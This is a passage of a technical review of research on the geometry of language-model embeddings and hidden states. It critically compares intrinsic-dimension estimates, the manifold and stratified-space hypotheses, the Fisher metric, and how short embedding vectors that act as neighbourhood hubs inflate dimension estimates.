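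The two columns also give reason to doubt the slopes estimated for individual tokens. Half of GPT-2's tokens have a dimension of at least 389 at the smaller radius, and three-quarters have a dimension of at most 32 at the larger radius, so at least a quarter of the vocabulary, more than 12,000 tokens, must meet both conditions. The slope for each of these tokens falls by a factor of at least 12, yet the test found a significant fall with no rise in only 49 cases. Unless the test compares other stretches of the curve, the slopes must be so uncertain that even a twelvefold drop is usually not significant. In that case, much of the variation between tokens may also come from this uncertainty.

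The drop from 389 to 14 is also consistent with Theorem 1. A single fibre bundle with a 14-dimensional base and 375-dimensional fibres would produce it, without pieces of different dimension. Such a bundle would be strange, though, because nearly all its dimensions would be in the fibres.

### From irregular to stratified

Robinson and colleagues state that their tests can reject a smooth structure around a token but can't identify what kind of singularity is there instead. From a picture of the tokens around "ember" in Mistral, they suggest possible cusps at "ember" and "P", and possible pinch points, like the narrow places between links in a chain of sausages, at ":" and "ly".

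Only one of these four tokens, "ember", is on the list of rejections. The picture also reduces 4,096 coordinates to three, which can create pinches that don't exist in the original embeddings, just as the shadow of a bent coat hanger can cross itself where the wire doesn't.

Carbone (2025) goes further in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, describing the results as compatible with strata of different dimensions that meet at singularities, which Carbone says correspond to words with several meanings. The results are compatible with such strata, but also with a tightly curved or unevenly filled manifold. The claim about words with several meanings goes beyond the evidence, because Robinson and colleagues offer ambiguous words only as one possible cause and didn't compare irregular tokens with regular ones.

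Simulated data could narrow the possibilities. One could scatter 50,257 points over a known smooth surface, with density as uneven as in GPT-2, then choose the reach by eye in the same way and run the test. About 50 rejections would show that the p-values are reliable and that uneven density has little effect on the test. Several hundred would mean that the test mostly responds to density. One could then add a few junctions between pieces of different dimension and see how many the test finds.

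## The case that hidden states lie on one smooth manifold

Context might smooth out an irregular embedding table. GPT-2 starts with the same vector for " you" in "See you" and "Thank you", but the two vectors differ after the first attention step. Each token's point in the table therefore becomes a cloud of hidden states, and these clouds may spread until they merge into a smooth surface.

### Dimension rises and then falls with depth

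The first evidence for such a surface came from image networks. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, plotted TwoNN estimates against depth for networks that classify photographs. The dimension rose in the early layers, often to more than 100, then fell to between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer. They called this profile a hunchback. Networks with random weights had a flat profile.

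They also checked whether the data filled a flat subspace. In the last hidden layer of one network, TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18, but PCA needed about 200 directions to cover 90% of the variance. A curved, low-dimensional surface would produce this gap, but so would many small flat pieces that point in different directions.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found a similar rise and fall in dimension in transformers for proteins and images. In protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 respectively. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, and in these layers a protein's nearest neighbours were most likely to be its distant evolutionary relatives. A preliminary analysis of a language model, Llama 2 70B, showed a less regular profile with three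 peaks.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the dimension of the hidden states at each layer of five language models, using the last token of thousands of 20-token texts. Each model had about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The dimension was high from about layer 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and it rose later in the fifth. When they shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models also had no peak.

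They then trained small classifiers on the hidden states. Around the peak, the classifiers got worse at recovering the length of a text or whether it contained a given word, but came close to their best accuracy at detecting whether words had been swapped or replaced with out-of-place ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the peak an "abstraction phase", in which the model moves from the wording of a text to its grammar and meaning. The peak coincides with this change, but they acknowledge they have not shown that the extra dimensions cause it.

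Valeriani and colleagues had placed meaning in the trough after the peak. The two groups may disagree partly because Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and looked at nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy also stayed high after the peak, so meaning may first become available at the peak and remain so in the trough.

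### One manifold per layer

Mabrok turns these observations into a formal hypothesis that, for every layer, one smooth, compact, connected manifold contains every hidden state the layer can produce. "Connected" means that the manifold is in one piece, and "compact" means roughly that it has finite extent and no missing edges. Its dimension may change from layer to layer but is always far below the number of coordinates in a hidden state. Under the hypothesis, the token embeddings also lie on the manifold of layer 0, before any processing.

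Taken literally, the hypothesis that hidden states lie on one smooth manifold can hardly be false. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so its possible hidden states, like the tokens in the table, form a finite (if astronomically large) set, and some smooth manifold will fit any finite set. Setting a minimum reach for the manifold would make the hypothesis testable, but Mabrok doesn't set one.

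Mabrok's claim about layer 0 is also hard to reconcile with Robinson and colleagues' finding, which Mabrok accepts, that token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis. Most of Mabrok's discussion starts at layer 1 instead, but this doesn't solve the problem, because Mabrok defines each layer's update as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse. A diffeomorphism can't remove a singular point, so it couldn't turn an irregular set of token embeddings into a smooth surface. It also can't change the dimension, yet the measured dimension changes from layer to layer.

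This looks like a flaw in the formalism more than in the idea. The two texts that end in " you" show that a layer's update depends on the earlier tokens as well as the current hidden state. That dependence might smooth out the table. *Curved Inference* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that context may smooth some irregular tokens while others cause spikes in curvature.

### Distance as a change in the predicted words

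A manifold also needs a notion of distance. Mabrok argues that ordinary distance is a poor guide to meaning, because two hidden states may lie far apart and give the same predictions. The alternative is the Fisher metric, which measures a small step by how much it changes the probabilities of the next token:

G(h) = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W

W is the output table, p is the list of next-token probabilities at h, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. The squared length of a small step δ is δᵀ G δ, which equals the probability-weighted variance of the changes the step makes to the logits. A step that raises every logit by the same amount has length zero, because it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

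Suppose that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" with the row (1, 0) and "no" with the row (−1, 0), and that p is now the probability of "yes". The matrix in the middle becomes p(1 − p) times a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so

squared length = p(1 − p) × (change in the gap between the two logits)²

A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate raises the "yes" logit by 0.1 and lowers the "no" logit by 0.1, so the gap between them changes by 0.2. A step along the second coordinate changes neither logit.

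| Probability of "yes" before | Step of 0.1 along | Probability after | Fisher length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | first coordinate | 55% | 0.10 |
| 99% | first coordinate | 99.2% | 0.02 |
| 50% | second coordinate | 50% | 0 |

The three steps have the same ordinary length, but the first counts five times as much as the second because it changes the answer to an open question, while the second makes a nearly certain answer slightly more certain.

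The formula works well in practice. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to hidden states in 11 models and compared the predicted change in output with the measured one. The median ratio was 1.000, and the 99 ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. Picozzi made these changes at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the models' depth, where the formula needs an extra factor for how the remaining layers transform the change. Mabrok's version applies directly only to the final hidden state. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) had already derived the formula, although Mabrok presents this use of the metric as new.

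However, the Fisher metric is not evidence for a manifold, because one can compute it at any point of the latent space, whatever shape the hidden states have. Its eigenvalues also don't separate some 20 important directions from the rest. Picozzi found that they fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank, so the second is about half the first and the tenth about a tenth of it, with no sharp drop.

Mabrok's measurements of dimension and curvature rely on ordinary distances and PCA instead. Picozzi points out that one can stretch the hidden states in some directions and adjust the later weights to compensate, without changing the model's predictions at all. The stretching doesn't change the true dimension, but it can change which states are nearest neighbours, and therefore the estimates.

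### Dimension and curvature in six models

Mabrok ran Wikipedia passages through six models and kept about 1,800 hidden states per layer. The peaks in the table exclude layer 0.

| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN peak | Share of coordinates | MLE peak | MLE, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% | 27.0 | 17.4 |
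| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% | 29.8 | 14.1 |

All six profiles of intrinsic dimension rise to a peak at 40 to 60% of the model's depth and then fall. The peak TwoNN estimates are between 19 and 22, even though the hidden states of the largest models have almost three times as many coordinates as those of the smallest. Mabrok infers that this structure comes from the task of predicting text and doesn't depend on a particular model design.

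The agreement may partly reflect a limit of the method. Ansuini and colleagues warn that TwoNN values above about 20 are only lower bounds, and in Quemy's simulations a cloud of dimension 40 gave an estimate of 28. In every family, the larger model also has the higher peak, by only 0.4 to 1.4 with TwoNN but by 2.8 to 4.1 with MLE.

A bigger problem is that each estimate pools all the hidden states in a layer. If half of them lay on a piece of dimension 12 and half on a piece of dimension 60, the TwoNN formula would give 20. Mabrok doesn't report how the dimension varies from one hidden state to another, and that variation distinguishes a stratified space from a single manifold.

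The odd MLE values at layer 0 could come from repeated tokens rather than from an irregular embedding table. Pythia adds no position vector at the start, so every " the" has exactly the same vector at layer 0. A rarer token may then have many copies of " the" among its neighbours, all at the same distance, and this alone would give a very high dimension estimate. Mabrok instead takes the odd values as a sign that the manifold appears only once the model starts processing.

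To measure curvature, Mabrok took the nearest neighbours of each hidden state, fitted a flat subspace to them with PCA and computed the share of variance the subspace did not capture. This share was around one part in 100,000 in every layer. Mabrok also estimated how much the fitted subspace turns between neighbouring points and found that the turning was bounded.

The leftover variance is hard to interpret because Mabrok states neither the number of neighbours nor the number of directions in the subspace. With 21 neighbours and 20 directions, for example, the leftover variance would be zero whatever the shape. Any finite sample also gives a finite amount of turning, so we learn little from the word "bounded" without a figure to compare it with.

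Even a perfect flat fit would not rule out that the hidden states lie on several pieces. Two planes that cross have no curvature except along the line where they meet, and both lie in a three-dimensional subspace. Local PCA that kept three directions would therefore leave no residual at any point, although the union of the planes is not a manifold.

Mabrok's plots don't settle the matter either. Most of them were made with UMAP, which assumes that the data lie on a manifold and so produces a tidy picture from any data. The pictures of the final layer show well-separated clusters, which seem at odds with a connected space, though UMAP can also create gaps that don't exist in the data. Mabrok also used spectral embedding, which arranged the points along a parabola, and describes this as a one-dimensional backbone. But spectral embedding turns almost any long, thin cloud of points into a parabola,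 because its first two coordinates are then roughly cos πx and cos 2πx, where x is the position along the cloud, and cos 2πx = 2 cos² πx − 1.

### One surface or many patches

Mabrok suggests testing the hypothesis by estimating the dimension at several neighbourhood sizes, and takes a large change in the estimate to mean that the hidden states don't lie on a single well-defined manifold. Mabrok reports no such test, but *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* reports one for eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The estimate changes markedly once a neighbourhood grows beyond the cloud of hidden states for a single word. This counts against the hypothesis by Mabrok's criterion, but the criterion is too strict, because a smooth surface on which the points gather in crowded patches could also fail it.

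Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B as such patches. They fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million hidden states per layer, and approximated each state as

x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of its region, the columns of W (here not the output table) are ten directions that belong to the region, and z holds ten weights. Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others cover a broad theme such as films. A larger subject like emotions usually takes up several neighbouring regions. The regions are also useful, because moving a hidden state towards a region's centre usually steered the model better than features from sparse autoencoders did.

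This supports the local part of Mabrok's account in larger models, but not the claim of a single surface, because flat regions can approximate either one smooth surface or many separate ones. Shafran and colleagues chose the number of regions and the number of directions, ten, in advance, so neither is a finding about the models. For embedding tables, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) also makes only a local assumption, that small neighbourhoods of related tokens lie near one manifold or a few. This assumption is enough for most practical uses of tangent directions.

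Mabrok also allows that hidden states might form folds or cusps where context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, or separate pieces for different languages. Mabrok describes the points where smoothness fails as a set of zero volume. But the singular points of a stratified space can also have zero volume, just as the line where two planes cross has no area. With these exceptions, the hypothesis differs from the stratified account mainly in requiring all the pieces to have the same dimension, which a pooled estimate can't test.

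The most direct comparison would be to run Robinson and colleagues' test on hidden states from successive layers and see whether the rejections disappear. This comparison would need simulated data as a control, because the edge of a word's cloud could produce a knee even on a smooth surface.

### Larger and newer models

The newest models Mabrok tested are from the Pythia family, released in 2023, and the largest of these has a billion parameters. Work on larger models confirms that the dimension is low but gives less support to a constant peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of every model it covers, all of which have hidden states with more than 3,500 coordinates. The OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models have a second peak near the last layer. *Local and Global Regimes* finds that such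 a late peak can be an artefact, but that the middle peak appears at every neighbourhood size.

Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and found that the peak dimension grows with model size, though more slowly than the number of coordinates. Mabrok acknowledges that the dimension may increase in much larger models.

How the dimension changes across layers is less settled. In *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024), which includes Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the dimension in the second half of the network depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. An estimate therefore applies only to a particular layer and a particular set of texts. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that newer models settle more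 consistently on compact, low-dimensional sets, as Mabrok would expect. But in that paper the dimension falls rapidly through the layers, without rising first.

*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) is the widest survey, but it measures something slightly different. It applies PCA to 58 models with up to 72 billion parameters to estimate how much of its width each feed-forward layer needs. The middle layers usually need the most. A Qwen model with random weights needed about 91% of the width and had no peak in the middle layers, so training creates this pattern. Within most model families, the share of the width needed tends to rise with model size, whereas in Mabrok's six models it falls. Both results can be true because PCA also counts the directions into which a curved surface bends.

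## Whether short vectors near the origin create the spread of dimensions

Neighbour-ratio methods assign a very high dimension to a token whose nearest neighbours all lie at almost the same distance from it. The token may really lie in a piece of the space with hundreds of dimensions. Quemy argues that the estimate could also be high because a few short vectors in the embedding table are the nearest neighbours of almost every other token. The Pythia models are a good test of this idea because their embedding tables seemed to gain dimensions as the models grew.

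### Dimension and model size in Pythia

*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) covers nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of each model's token embeddings using MLE with five neighbours and takes the harmonic mean over all tokens.

The estimates fall from 35 for the smallest model to 25 for the one with 410 million parameters, and are between 32 and 37 for the next three sizes. They then jump to 78 at 6.9 billion parameters and 122 at 12 billion. Even 122 is small compared with the largest model's 5,120 coordinates, so Kataiwa and colleagues conclude that about 98% of the coordinates are redundant in all but the smallest models.

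The dimension estimates may also help developers choose a rank for LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA trains a correction to a table of the model's weights, and the rank is the number of independent directions the correction can have. When Kataiwa and colleagues applied LoRA to the embedding table of the 410-million-parameter model, its predictions improved sharply at a rank of about 25, the same as their estimate of the dimension.

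Trained vectors have a much lower dimension than random ones. The same method estimated a dimension of 130 for random points in 300 dimensions, but only 13 to 25 for three older sets of word vectors with 300 coordinates.

### Why short vectors raise the estimate

Suppose that most token vectors have length 10 and point in unrelated directions. In a space with hundreds of coordinates, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so two of these vectors are about √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 apart. Now add two very short vectors, with lengths 0.3 and 0.5. Their distances from an ordinary vector are about

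√(10² + 0.3²) = 10.0045 and √(10² + 0.5²) = 10.0125

The short vectors are therefore the two nearest neighbours of every ordinary token, regardless of the token's meaning. The ratio of the token's distances to them is 1.0008, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.0008, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1,250.

The effect doesn't occur for a token if other tokens' vectors are closer to it than the short vectors are. Two vectors of length R with cosine similarity c are R√(2 − 2c) apart, which is less than R only if c is above 0.5. The effect is strongest for long vectors, because the difference between the two short neighbours matters less from farther away. If the ordinary vector has length 20 instead of 10, the same two short vectors give a dimension of about 5,000.

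Estimates from volume growth have the same problem, because a few hundred short vectors at almost the same distance make the count jump.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found similar hubs in the output tables of five models. They counted how often each token appeared among the ten nearest neighbours of other tokens. The average is ten by definition, but in every model some tokens appeared at least 100 times. Most of the top hubs were junk tokens, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and the placeholder "madeupword0000" in OPT.

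Hubs, points that are the nearest neighbour of many others, can form even when no vectors are close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues plotted 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most were about 25 and none was below 20. When distances are this similar, a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest can become a hub.

These hubs are mainly a problem for researchers, because a model never computes the distance between two tokens when it chooses the next one.

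### Removing the short vectors

Quemy reproduced the Pythia estimates, then deleted the shortest 10% of the vectors in each embedding table and measured again. As controls, Quemy deleted a random 10% or the longest 10% instead. Quemy also tried keeping every vector but rescaling it to length 1. The table gives the MLE dimension with five neighbours for eight of the models.

| Model | All vectors | Without shortest 10% | Without random 10% | Without longest 10% | All rescaled to length 1 |
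|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 10 | 29 | 32 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 34 | 10 | 37 | 39 | 10 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 20 | 67 | 88 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 77 | 88 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 804 | 1,004 | 34 |

Deleting random vectors leaves the dimension estimate unchanged or raises it slightly, so the large drops don't come from having fewer points. Gemma-4 is a useful check because all its vectors have the same length by design, and its estimate doesn't change. In Qwen 3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the vectors contains the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the other tokens.

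Very few short vectors are enough to raise the estimate. When Quemy put back a random quarter of the deleted vectors, the estimate for Pythia-160M returned from 10 to 26, and GLM-4.7's rose from 18 to 78. Pythia-160M's table also has 27 padding rows, which correspond to no token. Deleting the rest of the shortest tenth but keeping these 27 left the estimate at 26. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since 27 rows out of 50,304 can hardly change the true shape of the vocabulary.

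The growth with model size mostly disappears too. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowers the estimate from 78 to 15 for Pythia-6.9B and from 122 to 17 for Pythia-12B, and rescaling the vectors gives the same 15 and 17. The four smaller Pythia models are all at about 10, so the largest is still 70% higher, although Quemy calls the corrected estimates flat. Larger models may therefore have slightly higher-dimensional embedding tables.

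The correction strengthens Kataiwa and colleagues' claim about redundancy, since 17 dimensions would leave 99.7% of the largest model's coordinates unused. But it undermines the match they found between embedding dimension and LoRA rank. The corrected dimension for the 410-million-parameter model is 9.5, so the improvement at rank 25 was probably either a coincidence or a reflection of the number of flat dimensions needed to contain a curved surface.

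Quemy also proposes a quick warning sign, comparing the 1st percentile of vector length with the median, but it isn't very reliable. The 1st percentile is lower in GPT-2 (75% of the median) than in Pythia-160M (84%), yet GPT-2's estimate barely changes and Pythia-160M's falls by almost two-thirds. Pythia-160M has 281 vectors shorter than half the median, but they make up only 0.6% of the table, so the 1st percentile misses them. The full distribution of lengths would reveal them.

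### Where short vectors come from

Some short vectors belong to tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different texts, so its vocabulary can contain strings that are rare or absent in the training data, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such tokens can make a model produce nonsense.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for these under-trained tokens in many open models. They used the embeddings to pick the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then tested those tokens with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%, which was typically true of 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data, had 200 such tokens, while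 GPT-2 XL had 67.

How short an unseen token's vector is depends on how the embedding table is trained. If the input table is separate from the output table, the training text changes a token's input vector only when the token appears. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the values slightly at each step, so the vector of an unseen token drifts towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its initial value, which is usually small. In Pythia, weight decay applies only to vectors in use, so unseen tokens have vectors that are short but not near zero, as Land and Bartolo found.

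When a model shares one embedding table between input and output, as GPT-2 does, every training step changes every vector, because training lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens. The vectors of unseen tokens then move in a shared direction and don't necessarily shrink. This fits Quemy's results, in which only the three models with a shared table (GPT-2, Gemma-4 and Qwen 2.5-0.5B), of the eleven main models, have no vectors shorter than half the median length.

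But "under-trained" is a poor description of the shortest tenth of vectors as a whole. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, Quemy found that these vectors had moved as far from their starting values as longer vectors had. In GPT-2, short vectors tend to belong to frequent tokens. Quemy also checked 97 under-trained tokens in GPT-2. Half of them are in the shortest tenth, five times the share expected by chance, but they make up only 1% of the vectors in it.

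Unused tokens may also explain the equidistant tokens that Robinson and colleagues left out of their 2024 estimates for Llemma and Mistral. According to Land and Bartolo, the tokenizers of the Llama 2 and Mistral families have a token for every possible byte, including many for ordinary characters that already have a token of their own. The tokenizers never produce these duplicates from text. If the duplicates' vectors are near zero, they all lie at nearly the same distance from any other token.

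By leaving them out, Robinson and colleagues may have unknowingly removed the hub from these two models. They did not do the same for GPT-2, which could be why its median was so much higher.

### The dimension around each token in GPT-2

GPT-2 matters most for the stratified account because it has the widest well-supported spread of dimensions. It is also a difficult case for Quemy, since the dimension estimate for its whole embedding table hardly changes when the short vectors are removed.

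The harmonic mean explains most of this. If half the tokens have a dimension of 10 and half have a dimension of 500, the harmonic mean is about 20. If the 500 drops to 40, the mean falls only to 16. A large change in the highest estimates can therefore have little effect on the pooled figure.

Quemy also estimated the dimension token by token, using MLE with 20 neighbours. The median estimate was 52, and 22% of tokens had estimates above 300. After Quemy deleted the tenth of tokens with the shortest vectors, the median was 24 and no token was above 300. The deleted tokens had a median of only 14, so their removal alone doesn't explain why the high estimates disappeared. The estimate fell for 93.5% of the remaining tokens, and the highest estimates fell furthest. Long vectors were the most affected, as the mechanism predicts. Before the deletion, 54% of the longest quarter had estimates above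 300, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter.

GPT-2 has no near-zero vectors, but a milder version of the same effect can occur. If ordinary vectors have length R, a vector three-quarters as long is about 1.25R from an unrelated ordinary vector, while two unrelated ordinary vectors are 1.41R apart. The shorter vectors can therefore still become neighbours of tokens with few close relatives.

Quemy then ran the published manifold test on 4,000 of GPT-2's tokens, with and without the shortest tenth of the table.

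| | All vectors | Without shortest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median dimension, smaller radius | 507 | 41 |
| Share above 300, smaller radius | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension, larger radius | 46 | 57 |
| Tokens rejected as a manifold | 3 | 2 |

Robinson and colleagues reported medians of 389 and 14 at the two radii. Quemy attributes the higher small-radius figure to a different sample and range of distances, but doesn't explain why the large-radius figure is three times theirs.

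The deletion removes nearly all of the very high dimensions, which were the main evidence that GPT-2's tokens occupy pieces of very different dimension. It also removes the steep fall between the two radii, and the median slope now rises from 41 to 57. However, uneven density could produce a change of this size, and the number of rejections didn't increase.

The rejections are weak evidence either way. Quemy describes the few rejected tokens as genuine, but chance alone would produce at least as many. The sample is also too small to show whether the strongest rejections persist, since it would probably miss both GPT-2 tokens that passed the stricter threshold for multiple testing.

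The paper by Robinson and colleagues, which appeared more than a year before Quemy's, treats a high dimension around a token as a sign that many other tokens crowd around it. In Quemy's account, a token with a very high estimated dimension is more likely to be isolated, and short vectors stay on its list of neighbours because it has no closely related tokens to displace them.

### Whether the correction erases real structure

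A supporter of the stratified account could object that the short vectors are part of the table, and that deleting them may delete a stratum. This objection is partly justified for GPT-2, where the shortest tenth includes many common words. On average, 80% of a deleted token's ten nearest neighbours were also deleted, so these tokens do form a cluster. But deleting one stratum would not lower the dimension of another from 500 to 40. The dimension at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings, so it should change only if those surroundings included deleted tokens.

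Rescaling the vectors avoids deleting any, and for GPT-2 it gives the same median dimension per token, 24. It can change the shape, because it merges points that lie in the same direction from the origin. A line segment pointing away from the origin would shrink to a single point, two sheets at different distances could overlap, and some singular points could appear or disappear. But rescaling removes at most one dimension, length, at each point, so it could not flatten a real 500-dimensional stratum below 499 dimensions, and this loss can't explain a fall to 24.

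Rescaling doesn't always remove a hub. In GLM-4.7, it raises the MLE estimate from 71 to 90, because 485 vectors are nearly zero and point in the same direction. Rescaling moves them all to one point, so a token close to that point has five neighbours at the same distance. The formula implies that these ties raise the estimate, as the reported figures show, although Quemy writes that they lower it. TwoNN leaves out exact ties, and its estimate falls from 40 to 15 after rescaling. Rescaling and also deleting the shortest tenth of the vectors brings the MLE estimate down to 17.

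Nielsen and colleagues also found that hubs persisted in the output tables of four of their five models after rescaling. Quemy studied only input tables, so the output tables may need a different correction.

### What the corrected estimates leave open

Quemy argues that every region of a corrected table has about the same dimension, because the median dimension over cells of up to 800 tokens is close to the estimate for the whole table. In GPT-2, the middle half of the cells had dimensions between 11 and 12 even before the correction. But the median and the middle half could miss a small stratum. GPT-2's 1,694 tokens with digits would fill only about two of its 64 cells, and cells that mix numbers with other tokens would hide the difference in dimension.

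The hub could explain why numbers seemed so different from other tokens. Number tokens lie close to many similar tokens, so short vectors are less likely to be their nearest neighbours, and their dimension estimates stay low while those of other tokens rise. This could produce much of the gap between 16 and 498. Lee and colleagues found a much smaller gap with local PCA, which doesn't use distance ratios, and that fits this explanation. Comparing numbers with other tokens after rescaling would show how much of the difference is real.

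A simulation by Quemy suggests that the corrected estimates may not be true dimensions either. Quemy added a cluster of short vectors, up to 20% of the total, to the artificial clouds used to check the method. The median estimate over the cells didn't change, even though the same kind of cluster has a large effect in real tables.

If 50,000 vectors of length R pointed evenly in all directions within a ten-dimensional subspace, a typical vector's nearest neighbour would be only about 0.37R away. A near-zero vector, at a distance of about R, wouldn't be among its closest neighbours. In real embedding tables with a hub, short vectors are the nearest neighbours of most tokens, so those tables can't closely resemble this even ten-dimensional arrangement.

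Pairs of near-duplicates could also lower the estimates. Suppose "Police" is at a distance of 5 from " police" and 9 from its next-nearest token. The ratio is 1.8, which gives a dimension of 1.7, however many directions the rest of the vocabulary fills. Removing one member of each pair and measuring again would test how much of the low dimension comes from spelling variants.

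## What dimension estimates of hidden states measure

Estimates of the dimension of hidden states usually rise in a model's early layers and fall in later ones. There is a mathematical argument that true dimension can't rise from layer to layer, and experimental evidence that an estimate can describe either the contexts of a single word or the whole vocabulary, depending on the sample. Both are reasons to doubt the view of Mabrok and others that the rise and fall is a property of the surface on which the states lie.

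### Layers and stretching

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Rickmer Schulte and David Rügamer start from a property that most network layers share. A map f is Lipschitz if there is a limit L on how much it stretches distances:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Multiplying by a weight matrix, applying the usual activation functions, normalizing a vector and adding a correction to it are all Lipschitz operations, and so is any composition of them.

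They use pointwise dimension, an exact version of the slope of a volume-growth curve. Let μ(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of log μ(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero. On an evenly filled sheet, μ(r) is proportional to r², so the dimension is 2.

A layer f with Lipschitz constant L maps every point within r of x to within Lr of f(x). The ball of radius Lr around f(x) therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. If the input is two-dimensional, the ball around x holds probability proportional to r². If the output were three-dimensional, the ball around f(x) would hold probability proportional to (Lr)³. With L = 10 and both constants of proportionality equal to 1, this is 1,000r³, which is less than r² when r is below 0.001, a contradiction. A larger L only moves the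 contradiction to a smaller radius. The output therefore has at most two dimensions.

This reasoning applies at each point separately, so it also covers a union of manifolds with different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer tested this case on ResNet-34, an image network, and found that the estimates rose even among images of a single class. They conclude that the estimates don't track true dimension, not even with a consistent bias.

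The conclusion is sound for image networks when researchers use all of a layer's activations. It may not hold for language models, because most studies keep only the hidden state at the last token. Attention mixes in the earlier tokens, so that state isn't a function of the last token's state one layer below alone. For example, if every prompt given to Pythia ends with a full stop, all the last-token states are the same point before the first layer, because Pythia adds no position vector to its token embeddings. The states spread out after that layer. If the earlier vectors could vary continuously, the dimension at the last token could rise from zero without violating the theorem, which limits only the dimension of the states at all positions taken together.

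Standard attention is also Lipschitz only for inputs of limited size, but this hardly matters in practice because only a finite number of prompts fit in a model's context window.

### Why the exact dimension is zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer have a simpler argument. The vocabulary and every prompt are finite, so one can list all possible prompts in order of length. The set of hidden states that a model can produce is therefore countable, and any countable set has dimension zero. If a state occurs with probability c > 0, every ball around it has probability μ(r) of at least c, however small its radius r. As r shrinks to zero, log μ(r) stays between log c and 0 while log r goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero.

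This argument is correct, so every positive estimate is wrong if it is meant as the exact dimension. Schulte and Rügamer don't extend the argument to images. An image file also holds a finite list of numbers, but the light it records varies continuously, while two tokens have no natural halfway point between them.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so any set of stored points, including hidden states, has an exact dimension of zero. Researchers still test their estimators on simulated spheres, and nobody disputes the dimension those estimators should find. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics* (2022) estimates the dimension of discrete data by counting grid points within two chosen distances. On a square grid, 221 points can be reached from a given point in at most 10 steps along grid lines, and 841 in at most 20. Doubling the distance multiplies the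 count by 3.8, which gives a dimension of 1.93. This is close to 2, the dimension of a plane, because both distances are much larger than the grid spacing.

### The spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer also investigated what the estimates vary with. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and kept the last token's hidden state after each layer. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes the ratio of far to near distances towards 1. For example, if the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours grow from 10 and 11 to 20 and 21, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the estimated dimension rises from about 7 to 14.

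The hidden states also get longer from layer to layer, but this alone can't explain the rise in the dimension estimate. If every distance doubled, neighbours at distances 10 and 11 would be at 20 and 22, and the ratio would still be 1.10. The number of coordinates can't explain the rise either, since it is the same in every layer. The average cosine similarity between states changed little before the last layer.

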